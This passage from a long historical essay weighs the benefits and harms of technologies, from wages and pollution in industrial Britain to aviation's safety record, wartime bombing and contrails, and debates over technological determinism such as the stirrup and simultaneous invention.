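Population growth is also central to a recent argument over whether living standards fell worldwide in modern times. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel claimed in the journal *World Development* that the rise of capitalism from about 1500 caused a "dramatic deterioration" in human welfare, judging by wages, heights and death rates. In their account, conditions improved only from the 1880s in north-west Europe and from the mid-twentieth century elsewhere, mainly because of organised labour and public services. If they are right, the usual story of long-run progress greatly overstates what economic growth did by itself.

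The economic historian Mark Koyama disputes this in *More on Degrowth* (2026). He accepts that real wages fell in much of Europe after 1500 but attributes the fall to the aftermath of the Black Death. The plague killed so many people in the fourteenth century that labour became scarce and wages rose unusually high. Wages fell again as the population recovered, so a comparison that starts from the peak will show a decline whatever the economic system. London wages in the early fourteenth century, before the plague, were the lowest in the series that Sullivan and Hickel used. Koyama adds that wages held up best in London and Amsterdam, where capitalism was developing fastest, and fell in southern Europe.

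Sullivan and Hickel had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the political and economic system shapes how population affects wages. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why London and Amsterdam did better. Koyama's reply is convincing about European wages, but it hardly deals with heights, death rates or the people Europeans colonised, so it leaves much of the worldwide claim unanswered. The dispute is also more about an economic system than any particular technology. The evidence from Britain after 1770 shows the effect of machines on workers much more directly.

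### Engels' pause

Historians calculate real wages by dividing what workers earned by the cost of what they bought:

real wage index = (index of money earnings ÷ index of the cost of living) × 100

Suppose a worker's pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 15, while the cost of a typical family's food, rent, fuel and clothing rises from 8 shillings to 11. Pay is now 150 per cent of its old level and prices are 137.5 per cent of theirs, so the real wage index has risen from 100 to 109, and the worker can buy only 9 per cent more.

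Estimates of how much British real wages rose between 1780 and 1840 range from 12 per cent to 46.5 per cent, because historians differ on whose pay to include, how much unemployment to allow for and what a typical family bought.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, used the lowest of these figures. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent over the same 60 years. Over the next 60, it rose by 90 per cent and real wages rose by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that factory owners were growing rich on the misery of their workers.

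In Allen's explanation, new machines made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machines and buildings. Wages started to keep up with output only once there was enough capital for each worker to use the new technology fully. The inequality was therefore part of the process, because high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages.

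Allen's figures have become a standard warning in discussions of AI. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated them with newer estimates of national output. He found that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, not 46. The table shows his results, with 1770 set to 100, next to both economists' estimates of labour's share of national income.

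| | Output per worker | Real wages | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 | 57% | 56% |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 | 56% | 54% |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 61% | 50% |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 65% | 47% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 60% | 44% |

Allen and Crafts disagree about labour's share mainly because they adjusted wages using different prices. Allen used the prices of things workers bought, while Crafts used the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Suppose a mill's wages stay the same but the price of its cloth halves. The mill must now sell twice as much cloth to pay each worker, so labour costs it more, but a worker who spends most of the wage on bread is no better off. Crafts's method is the right one for measuring labour's share, and it suggests that capital gained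 at the expense of landowners. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, while land rents fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent.

This weakens the claim that machines transferred income from workers to factory owners, but workers still waited a long time for higher living standards. Even in Crafts's figures, average real wages rose by less than 5 per cent between 1790 and 1830, a pause of about 40 years, before rising by 30 per cent in the next 20. With the most optimistic wage series, there may have been no pause.

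Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a template for a technology that badly harms workers' living standards. This seems right for the average worker, partly because steam and the other new machines were still a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of workers. A technology that spread through most jobs within a few years could affect wages very differently.

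### War, food prices and population

Besides machines, expensive food also held back real wages. War with France, which lasted for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and several failed harvests raised food prices. From 1815 to 1846, the Corn Laws protected landowners' incomes by keeping out cheap foreign grain. Allen's model reproduces the pause in wage growth without any of these events, and he suggests that they may have been incidental. But the model's fit doesn't show that their effects were small. Between 1800 and 1830, wages grew by 0.59 per cent a year relative to the prices of British products, but by only 0.15 per cent relative to workers' cost of living. That suggests that expensive food accounts for a good part of the pause.

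The population was also growing three times as fast as before, at 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the old economy could have supported growth of just under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. By 1820 there were 35 per cent more people than that rate would have produced. In earlier centuries such an increase would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Instead they rose by about 12 per cent, which left them nearly 50 per cent higher than they would have been under the earlier pattern.

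This is probably the best argument that British industrialisation helped workers from early on, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without it. However, it treats population growth as independent of industry. If factory jobs encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children, then without them Britain would have had fewer people to feed, and the benefit of industrialisation would be smaller.

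### Weavers, Luddites and children

Machines were a disaster for some workers, such as handloom weavers. The weavers did well at first, because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Crafts reports that their pay rose from just over 6 shillings a week in 1770 to 23 shillings in 1805, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. By 1830 their pay had fallen back to just over 6 shillings, although prices were higher than in 1770, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

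The power loom eventually destroyed handloom weaving, but it didn't cause the whole fall in weavers' pay. Britain had only a few thousand power looms in 1813, when pay was already falling and people were still crowding into the trade. Weavers made up less than a twentieth of the workforce, so their losses hardly affected the national average wage.

The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had varied grievances. The first were stocking knitters around Nottingham. Their knitting frames were a sixteenth-century invention, and they mainly objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy goods and hired people without an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, skilled men called croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that did the same work with far fewer people. Expensive bread and the wartime closure of export markets made every grievance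 worse. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The machines had largely replaced the croppers within a generation, as the croppers had feared.

Farm labourers rioted in the early 1830s over threshing machines, which took away winter work that many of them depended on. New jobs did appear, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. But a weaver of 50 was unlikely to become a clerk, so these jobs mostly helped other people, or the weavers' children.

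Real wages also don't reflect changes in how long people worked or how young they started. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used witnesses' statements in court records to estimate how people spent their days, and found that the working year grew by perhaps a fifth between 1760 and 1830. If so, much of the small rise in earnings was payment for extra work, and pay per hour may have fallen. Factory machines did not cause all of the increase in working time, since many people who worked longer never worked in a factory.

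Children had always worked on farms and in cottages, but factories and mines often demanded longer and stricter hours. Jane Humphries, who studied more than 600 working men's autobiographies, found that boys in the early nineteenth century typically started work at about ten. An 1833 law banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older ones, and was the first to provide paid inspectors to enforce the rules. The worst of factory child labour therefore lasted for at least half a century after the first cotton mills, and ended partly because Parliament intervened.

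### Towns, sewage and coal smoke

Industrial towns had high death rates. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871, much faster than its sewers and clean water supply expanded. The table gives life expectancy at birth in years, from the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*.

| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 | +1.7 |
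| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 | +0.5 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 | +2.7 |
| Countryside | 43.3 | 46.5 | +3.2 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 | +0.1 |

Real wages rose by roughly 40 per cent over 50 years, but national life expectancy hardly changed. Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but migration from the countryside to towns, where people died younger, offset these gains. Army records also suggest that men born in the second quarter of the century were shorter than those born just before, though recruits may not have been typical of the population.

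Towns were unhealthy long before factories. Life expectancy in London was about 20 years in the 1750s. Dirty water, sewage and crowding would have killed many people in any fast-growing city, so researchers have tried to estimate how many deaths coal caused.

Because nobody measured air pollution at the time, Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, estimated each district's coal use from its industries and how much coal each one burned. They used wind patterns to distinguish the effect of smoke from other effects of living near factories. Infant mortality was 6 to 8 per cent higher where coal use was one standard deviation higher. Industrial coal accounted for about a third of the extra deaths in towns in 1851–60, and poor sanitation, crowding and other causes accounted for the rest.

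Smoke came to explain more of the link between crowding and death over time. Hanlon, in *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, attributes nearly 60 per cent of the link to industrial pollution by 1900, presumably because cleaner water was saving lives while coal use kept growing. The growth in coal use after 1851 shortened lives by at least 0.57 years on average, a loss Hanlon values at between a third of a year's GDP and a full year's. Spread over half a century, even the higher figure comes to about 2 per cent of GDP a year, which is a heavy cost but much smaller than the growth in income over the same period. The estimate counts only deaths, but bad air also stunted children, according to research on First World War soldiers described in the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*.

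The economist Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1981 that the costs of town life were small, because workers kept moving to dirty towns for only slightly higher pay. Hanlon (2016), in *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, points out that although smoke makes workers want more pay to live in a town, it also makes them less productive, so employers offer less. These effects partly cancel out, so the difference in pay can be small even if the harm is large. Hanlon instead studied employment in 31 English cities and found that a city whose coal use grew one standard deviation faster than average lost 21 to 26 percentage points of employment growth over 20 years, about half the usual growth.

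Much of this harm was avoidable with the technology of the time. A parliamentary commission reported in 1871 that industry could burn far less coal with simple, cheap improvements. But coal was cheap and other people breathed most of the smoke, so factory owners had little reason to make these improvements. Laws against smoke carried small fines and had large loopholes. One law covered only "black smoke", so owners avoided fines by claiming that their smoke was merely dark. Real wages had been rising steadily since the 1830s, but people in industrial towns were still breathing smoky air well into the twentieth century.

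## The record of aviation since 1903

Since the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, flying has gone from a stunt that often killed the pilot to one of the safest ways to travel. Unlike factory owners, whose smoke other people breathed, airlines have had a strong reason to prevent accidents, because crashes kill their own customers and crews and destroy expensive aircraft. But aircraft have also bombed cities, spread diseases and warmed the climate, mostly harming people who were not on board.

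### Deaths per boarding

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, measures airline safety by dividing passengers killed by boardings, which gives the chance that someone who boards a flight will die on it. Deaths per mile, a common alternative, make flying look safer as trips get longer, because most accidents happen near take-off or landing. The table shows Barnett's worldwide figures, which include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

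| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 2,857 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,333 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 769 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 73 |

A passenger's risk of dying fell by about 7 per cent a year, enough to halve it every decade. Airlines now carry at least 4 billion passengers a year. If flying were still as dangerous as it was in 1968–77, about 11,400 of them would die each year, compared with about 290 at the 2018–22 rate.

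The United States improved even faster. In the late 1990s its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), aimed to cut the death rate on scheduled flights by 80 per cent within about a decade. Barnett (2019) calculated that the risk of death per boarding fell by 98 per cent, from 1 in 2.2 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 127 million in 2007–15.

The latest figures are a little worse. The airlines' trade association counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025 (IATA, 2026). Eight of them killed a total of 394 people on board, about twice the 2021–25 average of 198 a year. Two crashes caused 77 per cent of those deaths, so a single year is weak evidence of a trend. The five-year average fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

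Safety also varies a lot between countries. In 2018–22, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Even so, MIT News reports that flying in today's riskier countries is safer than it was in the leading countries a few decades ago.

These figures leave out people killed on the ground. The Air India crash of June 2025 killed 241 people on board and 19 others. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 246 passengers and crew, not counting the hijackers, and about 2,700 people in the buildings. The figures also exclude small private planes, whose crashes kill more than 300 people in a typical year in the United States alone.

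### How airlines learned from crashes

Barnett attributes the improvement to better technology, training and regulation, but has not measured how much each contributed. Accident investigation is probably the best place to start explaining the improvement, because engineers and regulators learned from it what to fix.

The Comet was the first jet airliner. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the sea near Italy within three months of each other. After the first crash, engineers made some modifications without knowing the cause, and flights resumed. After the second, British investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. The metal split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and wreckage from the seabed showed similar damage. Manufacturers in other countries then designed and tested their own aircraft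 to avoid this kind of metal fatigue.

International rules now require countries to investigate serious accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa. African airlines had 9.4 accidents per million flights in 2021–25, compared with 1.3 worldwide. Poor investigation may contribute to the higher accident rate in Africa, but countries that can't afford investigators may also have worse runways and less money for training.

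Airlines also learn from mistakes that don't cause a crash. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early and hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

Partly in response, the FAA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to confess to their regulator. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

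Regulators also have to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. Under the usual standard, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers meet this standard mainly by fitting backups.

Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, and each fails on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one flight in 1,000 trillion. But if one flight in 100 million has an event that disables all three at once, the risk of losing all three is 10 million times higher. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a DC-10 over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached an airport at Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board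 died. The FAA then required changes to keep some hydraulic fluid in the system after damage like this.

Certification has also failed. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, a danger Boeing had underestimated. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. Investigators soon suspected the sensor and the software, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 people less than five months later. As with the Comet, the flights stopped only after the second crash. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

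Passengers can refuse to fly, which gives airlines and manufacturers a further reason to avoid crashes, though perhaps a weak one. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, crashes had little effect on demand for the airlines involved, and that they perhaps had some effect afterwards. Fear of flying can also lead people to travel in more dangerous ways. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying.

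Competition alone did not make airlines safe. *Airline Safety*, a study of the decade to 1986, found that the risk of death per flight was twelve times as high on new American jet airlines as on established ones. Most of the new airlines had no fatal crashes, but the group's higher risk still cancelled nearly half of the recent improvement in domestic jet safety.

Safety data prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years, and dangerously close in 85 of those cases. The FAA had records that showed the danger but had not moved the helicopter route.

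### What direct flights did for cities and science

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much poorer the world would be without aircraft. Researchers have instead measured what additional flights do for the places they connect. Comparing cities that have many flights with cities that have few would be misleading, because airlines add flights to cities that are already growing.

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2018), in *Long-Range Growth*, avoided this problem by using crew rules. A flight of more than 12 hours, or about 6,000 miles, needs extra crew and somewhere for them to sleep, which makes it much more expensive. The limit began to matter more around 1990, when airlines started flying new long-range jets. Shanghai has had direct flights to Milan, 5,650 miles away, since 2003, but had none to Madrid, 6,350 miles away, before 2016.

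In a 2016 draft, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott counted the major airports between 5,500 and 6,500 miles from each airport and calculated what share were less than 6,000 miles away. A high share is largely an accident of geography. They found that being in the top quarter of airports by this share, rather than the bottom quarter, gave an airport about 0.75 more long-haul connections. The average airport had 2.8.

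Places near these lucky airports had grown faster by 2010, judging by their brightness at night in satellite images. Places further away did not seem to lose out. The effect was fairly small, with additional flights explaining only 3 to 6 per cent of the growth in brightness in a typical place. Direct flights also increased cross-border ownership of companies. In about three-quarters of the new links, a company in a rich country owned one in a middle-income country.

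The poorest cities gained almost nothing. Vientiane in Laos was very well placed under the 6,000-mile rule, but airlines did not find it worth flying to. Like electricity, aviation benefited places most when they already had the income to use it.

Like the Kenyan trial, this research measures the value of one more connection, not of the whole network. As with the railways, some of the gain may have come at the expense of other places, for example if a company invested in Shanghai instead of Jakarta because Shanghai had a direct flight.

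Cheaper flights seem to help scientists work together. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) followed more than 20,000 American chemists and other faculty in chemistry departments. After the low-cost carrier Southwest Airlines began flying between two universities' local airports, collaborations between their chemists increased by 30 to 110 per cent. Good scientists in weaker departments gained most, while women did not seem to benefit. The number of novel and highly cited papers also rose. This is reasonable evidence that cheap travel improves research, although some scientists may have replaced a local partner with a distant one.

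### Bombing in the Second World War

Some early enthusiasts hoped that aircraft would end war, but an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, eight years after the first flight. The worst harm came in the Second World War. The table gives low and high estimates of deaths from bombing, most of them civilian, in the countries that suffered most.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
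| Germany | 305,000 | 635,000 |
| Japan | 241,000 | 900,000 |
| China | 260,000 | 351,000 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Britain | 60,000 | 61,000 |
| France | 54,000 | 67,000 |
| Soviet Union | 51,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 1.03 million | 2.61 million |

The true total is probably near the low end. Stephenson (2013), reviewing the historian Richard Overy's *The Bombing War*, notes that wartime propaganda put the deaths in Dresden at 250,000, about ten times the current estimate. Overy's figure for Germany is 353,000. *Wreaking havoc from the skies over Europe*, in the Irish Times, puts civilian deaths across Europe at about 500,000. Snow, in *Death from the Clouds*, a review of a later book by Overy, puts Japanese civilian deaths at more than 300,000, including those from the two atomic bombs. Adding China brings these figures to between 1.1 and 1.2 million.

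The American government sent a large team to Germany and Japan to find out what the bombing had achieved. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) concluded that Allied air power was decisive in western Europe, but that British raids on German cities before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected war production. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, output usually recovered within weeks, and people kept working even though morale fell.

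Attacks on railways and canals did much more damage to the German economy. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 by early March 1945, and factories ran out of coal. According to Stephenson, Overy is more sceptical about the bombing as a whole, and found that no country's bombing significantly reduced its enemy's war production and that the main effect was to destroy buildings and kill civilians. In both accounts, killing people in cities did less to win the war than attacking transport and oil.

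In Japan, the Survey found that by July 1945 output had fallen to 27 per cent of its peak in factories damaged by bombs and 54 per cent in undamaged ones. The fall in undamaged factories came partly from the naval blockade, which had cut off raw materials, but air raids also kept workers away and disrupted supplies. The Survey thought that cutting Japan's railways would have crippled the economy more efficiently than destroying its cities.

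Bombing helped convince the Japanese that they would lose. The share who expected defeat rose from 2 per cent in June 1944 to 68 per cent just before the surrender, and more than half of those gave air attacks as their main reason. However, ordinary people did not decide when to surrender, and they gave these answers to officials from the country that had just defeated them. The Budapest Times' *Rain of Ruin* (2025) reports that Overy rejects the view that bombing alone caused the surrender.

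Deaths from bombing are an imperfect measure of the deaths that aircraft added, because without aircraft, armies would have relied more on artillery and blockades, which also kill civilians. Aircraft helped the Allies win, but they had also helped Germany conquer much of Europe.

### Spreading disease

Aircraft spread disease mainly by carrying infected people to new places, where they infect others after landing. The physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing showed in 2013 that passenger traffic predicts where an epidemic will arrive next much better than distance does. They defined the effective distance from one city to another as

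d = 1 − ln(P)

Here P is the share of travellers leaving the first city who go to the second, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 0.1 per cent of travellers go directly, d is 7.9. If 20 per cent instead go to a hub, and 5 per cent of those leaving the hub go to the second city, the two steps are 2.6 and 4.0, for a total of 6.6. The disease will therefore probably arrive through the hub. In the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the influenza pandemic of 2009, the time a disease took to reach a country rose almost linearly with effective distance.

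Once an epidemic is growing quickly, restricting flights mostly delays its spread. Suppose that infections double every five days and a government stops 90 per cent of travel. The outbreak abroad must then grow tenfold before as many infected passengers arrive as did before the restrictions, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 17 days. Using a model of the Covid-19 pandemic, the physicist Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues found in 2020 that the travel ban around Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days. The ban had a larger effect in other countries, where it cut imported cases by nearly 80 per cent for a few weeks.

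The influenza of 1889 went around the world in about four months by train and ship, so aviation can't be responsible for all the deaths from Covid-19. But sea voyages of several weeks were long enough for symptoms of many diseases to appear before the ship arrived, which made quarantine easier. Faster spread by air also leaves less time to develop a vaccine. No one has a good estimate of how many deaths this faster spread has caused.

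Barnett and a colleague estimated one small part of the harm, the deaths that resulted from people catching Covid-19 on planes. They put the total at about 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people whom the passengers later infected. That is about 1,700 a year, more than eight times the recent average for airline accidents. The safety series includes none of these deaths.

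### Warming and who flies

Aviation emits about 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 2.4 per cent of human emissions of the gas. Aircraft exhaust also contains water vapour and soot, which in cold, humid air form contrails, long-lasting clouds that trap heat. Nitrogen oxides from the engines affect other greenhouse gases. The atmospheric scientist David Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that aviation causes about 3.5 per cent of human warming influence, and that carbon dioxide accounts for only a third of that. The contrail estimate is much less certain than the carbon dioxide estimate. Contrails also disappear within hours, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

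A small minority of people do most of the flying. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimated that only 11 per cent of the world's population flew in 2018 and at most 4 per cent flew abroad. About 1 per cent of people probably caused more than half of the emissions from passenger flights, and many of the people most exposed to warming have never flown.

### Adding up the account

Deaths are the easiest effects to compare. At the 2021–25 average, airline accidents would take more than 5,500 years to kill as many people as bombing did in the Second World War. Airlines may save lives overall by replacing more dangerous travel. The transport economist Ian Savage calculated that cars and light trucks in the United States killed 7.3 people per billion passenger-miles in 2000–09, compared with 0.07 for airlines. Americans fly about 750 billion miles a year on domestic flights. If they drove a tenth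 of that distance instead, about 540 more people would die each year at those rates, though the number could be lower because motorways are safer than the average road.

Warming could be by far the largest continuing cause of death from aviation. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, a year of aviation's emissions would cause about 225,000 deaths. The estimate assumes about 4 °C of warming by the end of the century, and would be roughly half as high if countries cut emissions sharply. It depends on a few studies of how heat affects death rates, and its margin of error includes zero. But even if it is a hundred times too high, a year of emissions would cause more than ten times as many deaths as a year of accidents.

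American government estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide have ranged from about $51 to $190 in recent years. At a quarter of a tonne per boarding, that is $13 to $48, before counting contrails. Flying is still a net benefit by this measure if passengers would on average have paid at least that much more than they did. This seems likely for many trips, but most of the damage falls on people other than the passengers who benefit.

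Some of aviation's benefits and harms have no common unit. A flight to a parent's funeral may be worth far more to someone than the ticket price. A scientific collaboration may lead nowhere or produce a new drug. It is also unclear how much aircraft contributed to the defeat of Nazi Germany, or how to weigh that contribution against the people they killed.

Whether aviation looks like a net benefit depends heavily on the period. In 1945 airlines carried only about 9 million passengers, and bombing had just killed more than a million people, so it would have been hard to call aviation's first four decades a net benefit. The decades since look much better, mainly because billions of people have flown and no later bombing campaign has killed as many. However, most of the damage from those flights' emissions is still to come.

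### Why crashes led to fixes and other harms did not

Crashes were unusually easy to learn from. Everyone knew when one had happened, and investigators could usually find the cause in the wreckage. Crashes in the early decades were frequent enough to reveal many faults, but no single crash was bad enough to end the industry. Pilots shared the danger with their passengers, and regulators could ground an aircraft. Each airline also wanted its rivals to be safe, since a crash could frighten people away from flying altogether.

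Air forces also learned from experience, but their goal was destruction. The British lost too many aircraft bombing German factories in daylight, so they switched to attacking cities at night. They dropped 16,000 tons of bombs in 1940 and 676,000 tons in 1944. The Survey found that, ton for ton, incendiary bombs did four to five times as much damage to German cities as explosives did. The people being bombed could not opt out, and no regulator could ground the bombers. No treaty explicitly banned the area bombing of cities until 1977, and several military powers, including the United States, have not ratified that treaty.

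Nobody can trace a particular death from warming to a particular flight, and most of the victims live in other countries or have not been born. Airlines pay little for the damage, partly because governments rarely tax fuel for international flights. Some of the damage would be cheap to prevent. In a 2020 study of flights over Japan, Roger Teoh and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of flights caused 80 per cent of the warming from contrails. Changing the altitude of a small number of flights could have prevented more than half of that warming while increasing total fuel use by about 0.01 per cent. Airlines have had little reason to do this because they pay nothing for the warming their contrails cause. The European Union did not require them to monitor these effects until 2025.

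## Whether inventions drive history

Airlines fixed the faults that killed their own passengers but did little about contrails, so aviation's effects have depended on people's incentives as well as on aircraft. Historians have long disagreed about how far this is true of inventions in general. Technological determinism is the view that technology is a main cause of social change and develops largely beyond deliberate social control. On that view, most of a new machine's consequences will follow whatever laws a society has. Critics reply that the people who decided how to use the machine deserve much of the credit and blame.

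### The stirrup and feudalism

The best-known determinist argument is about the stirrup. In the 1962 book *Medieval Technology and Social Change*, the American historian Lynn White credited it with creating feudalism, in which a lord granted land to a warrior in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. An earlier scholar, Heinrich Brunner, had argued that the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany, switched to cavalry in the eighth century to fight Muslim invaders from Spain. White kept the switch but gave it a different cause:

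1. The stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century.
2. It braced riders so well that they could hold a lance under one arm and strike with the combined weight of horse and rider.
3. The Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this advantage and rebuilt the army around mounted fighters.
4. Horses and armour were so expensive that Martel had to give these fighters land to support them.
5. The land grants grew into feudalism, which the Franks spread across much of Europe.

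The date is doubtful. Accounts of Martel's victory at Tours in 732 describe the Franks fighting on foot. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* quotes the military historian Matthew Bennett, who found no stirrups in western European pictures until at least a century after the supposed change.

Riders didn't need stirrups to use a lance either. The archaeologist Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns that gripped the rider, and the historian Ann Hyland tested one on horseback and found it secure enough for thrusting with a heavy lance. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured how hard riders could strike. Stirrups added less than 30 per cent to the force, while the saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy of the blow. In the Bayeux Tapestry, from the late eleventh century, Norman horsemen are still throwing their lances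 or stabbing overarm. The charge with a lance under the arm became common only in the twelfth century, about 400 years after Martel is supposed to have built an army around it.

White's argument about cost was stronger. Mounted warriors were expensive, and a ruler with little tax revenue had to pay them largely in land. But this is true of any heavy cavalry. Sloan (1994), in *The Stirrup Controversy*, points out that armoured horsemen fought effectively without stirrups long before 700, and that armies outside France later used stirrups without feudalism. Causation may even have run the other way, if lords who already kept small bands of strong fighters then bought them the best equipment for individual combat. The military historian Stephen Morillo suggests that early medieval governments were too weak to train good infantry, which left the fighting to landowners who could afford horses.

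The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton made a more general objection in a 1963 review. "The stirrup made new methods possible, not inevitable", they wrote, so the stirrup alone could not explain why people adopted those methods. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. White partly concedes this in his book, writing that a new device "merely opens a door".

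Arguments that trace a whole society back to one device tend to need many steps, as this one does, and each step adds a chance of error. If each of White's five steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were right would be only 33 per cent. Detailed rebuttals in 1970 largely settled the matter among specialists, but Hemming found much the same story in a university textbook from 2021.

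### A softer determinism

More careful versions of determinism have held up better. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. He then asks whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a particular technology imposes particular social relations.

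Heilbroner thinks inventions come in a rough order, because people can't build a machine before they have the necessary knowledge and skills. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-powered device in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large iron cylinders made accurately enough to fit a piston, and Watt still found these difficult to make. This account fits the countries that develop a technology first well, but latecomers can shorten the sequence, as Japan did when it moved quickly from steam to electricity.

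The claim about social relations is more limited than Marx's. A steam-powered factory needs workers who come to one place and keep the machinery's hours, and managers to coordinate them. It doesn't need capitalists, since the Soviet Union ran similar factories without them. Heilbroner also warns against attributing too much to machines. Japanese women were working in offices with hardly any typewriters, which counts against engineers' old claim that the typewriter brought women into offices.

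Heilbroner calls this position "soft determinism". It fits the history of British factories, where the machines required shifts and supervisors, but Parliament could limit children's working hours. The lack of control over technology may be temporary. Heilbroner sees it as a feature of societies where markets push new technology forward and governments have only rudimentary means of guiding it.

### Simultaneous invention

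Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which also suggests that technology follows an order. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries in a 1922 article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

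The list can't show that inventions in general are inevitable, because it leaves out those that only one person made and those that nobody made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared a later list of 264 cases with a simple chance model, in which an average of one person hits on each possible discovery. Under this model, discoveries made by two people should be three times as common as those made by three, and on the later list they were 3.5 times as common. The model also implies that 26 per cent of possible discoveries are made by two or more people, 37 per cent by only one, and 37 per cent by nobody. A long list of simultaneous inventions is therefore compatible with many feasible inventions going unmade, at least for a while.

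The list is much better evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Suppose the telephone was worth 100 units to the world. Without either Bell or Gray, the other would have supplied it, so the loss would have been close to zero. Without any telephone, the loss would have been 100. Biographies of inventors therefore exaggerate how much depended on one person, but we can't infer from this how much depended on the invention. Because inventors are replaceable, one who refuses to build something harmful may only delay it.

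### Counting what people use

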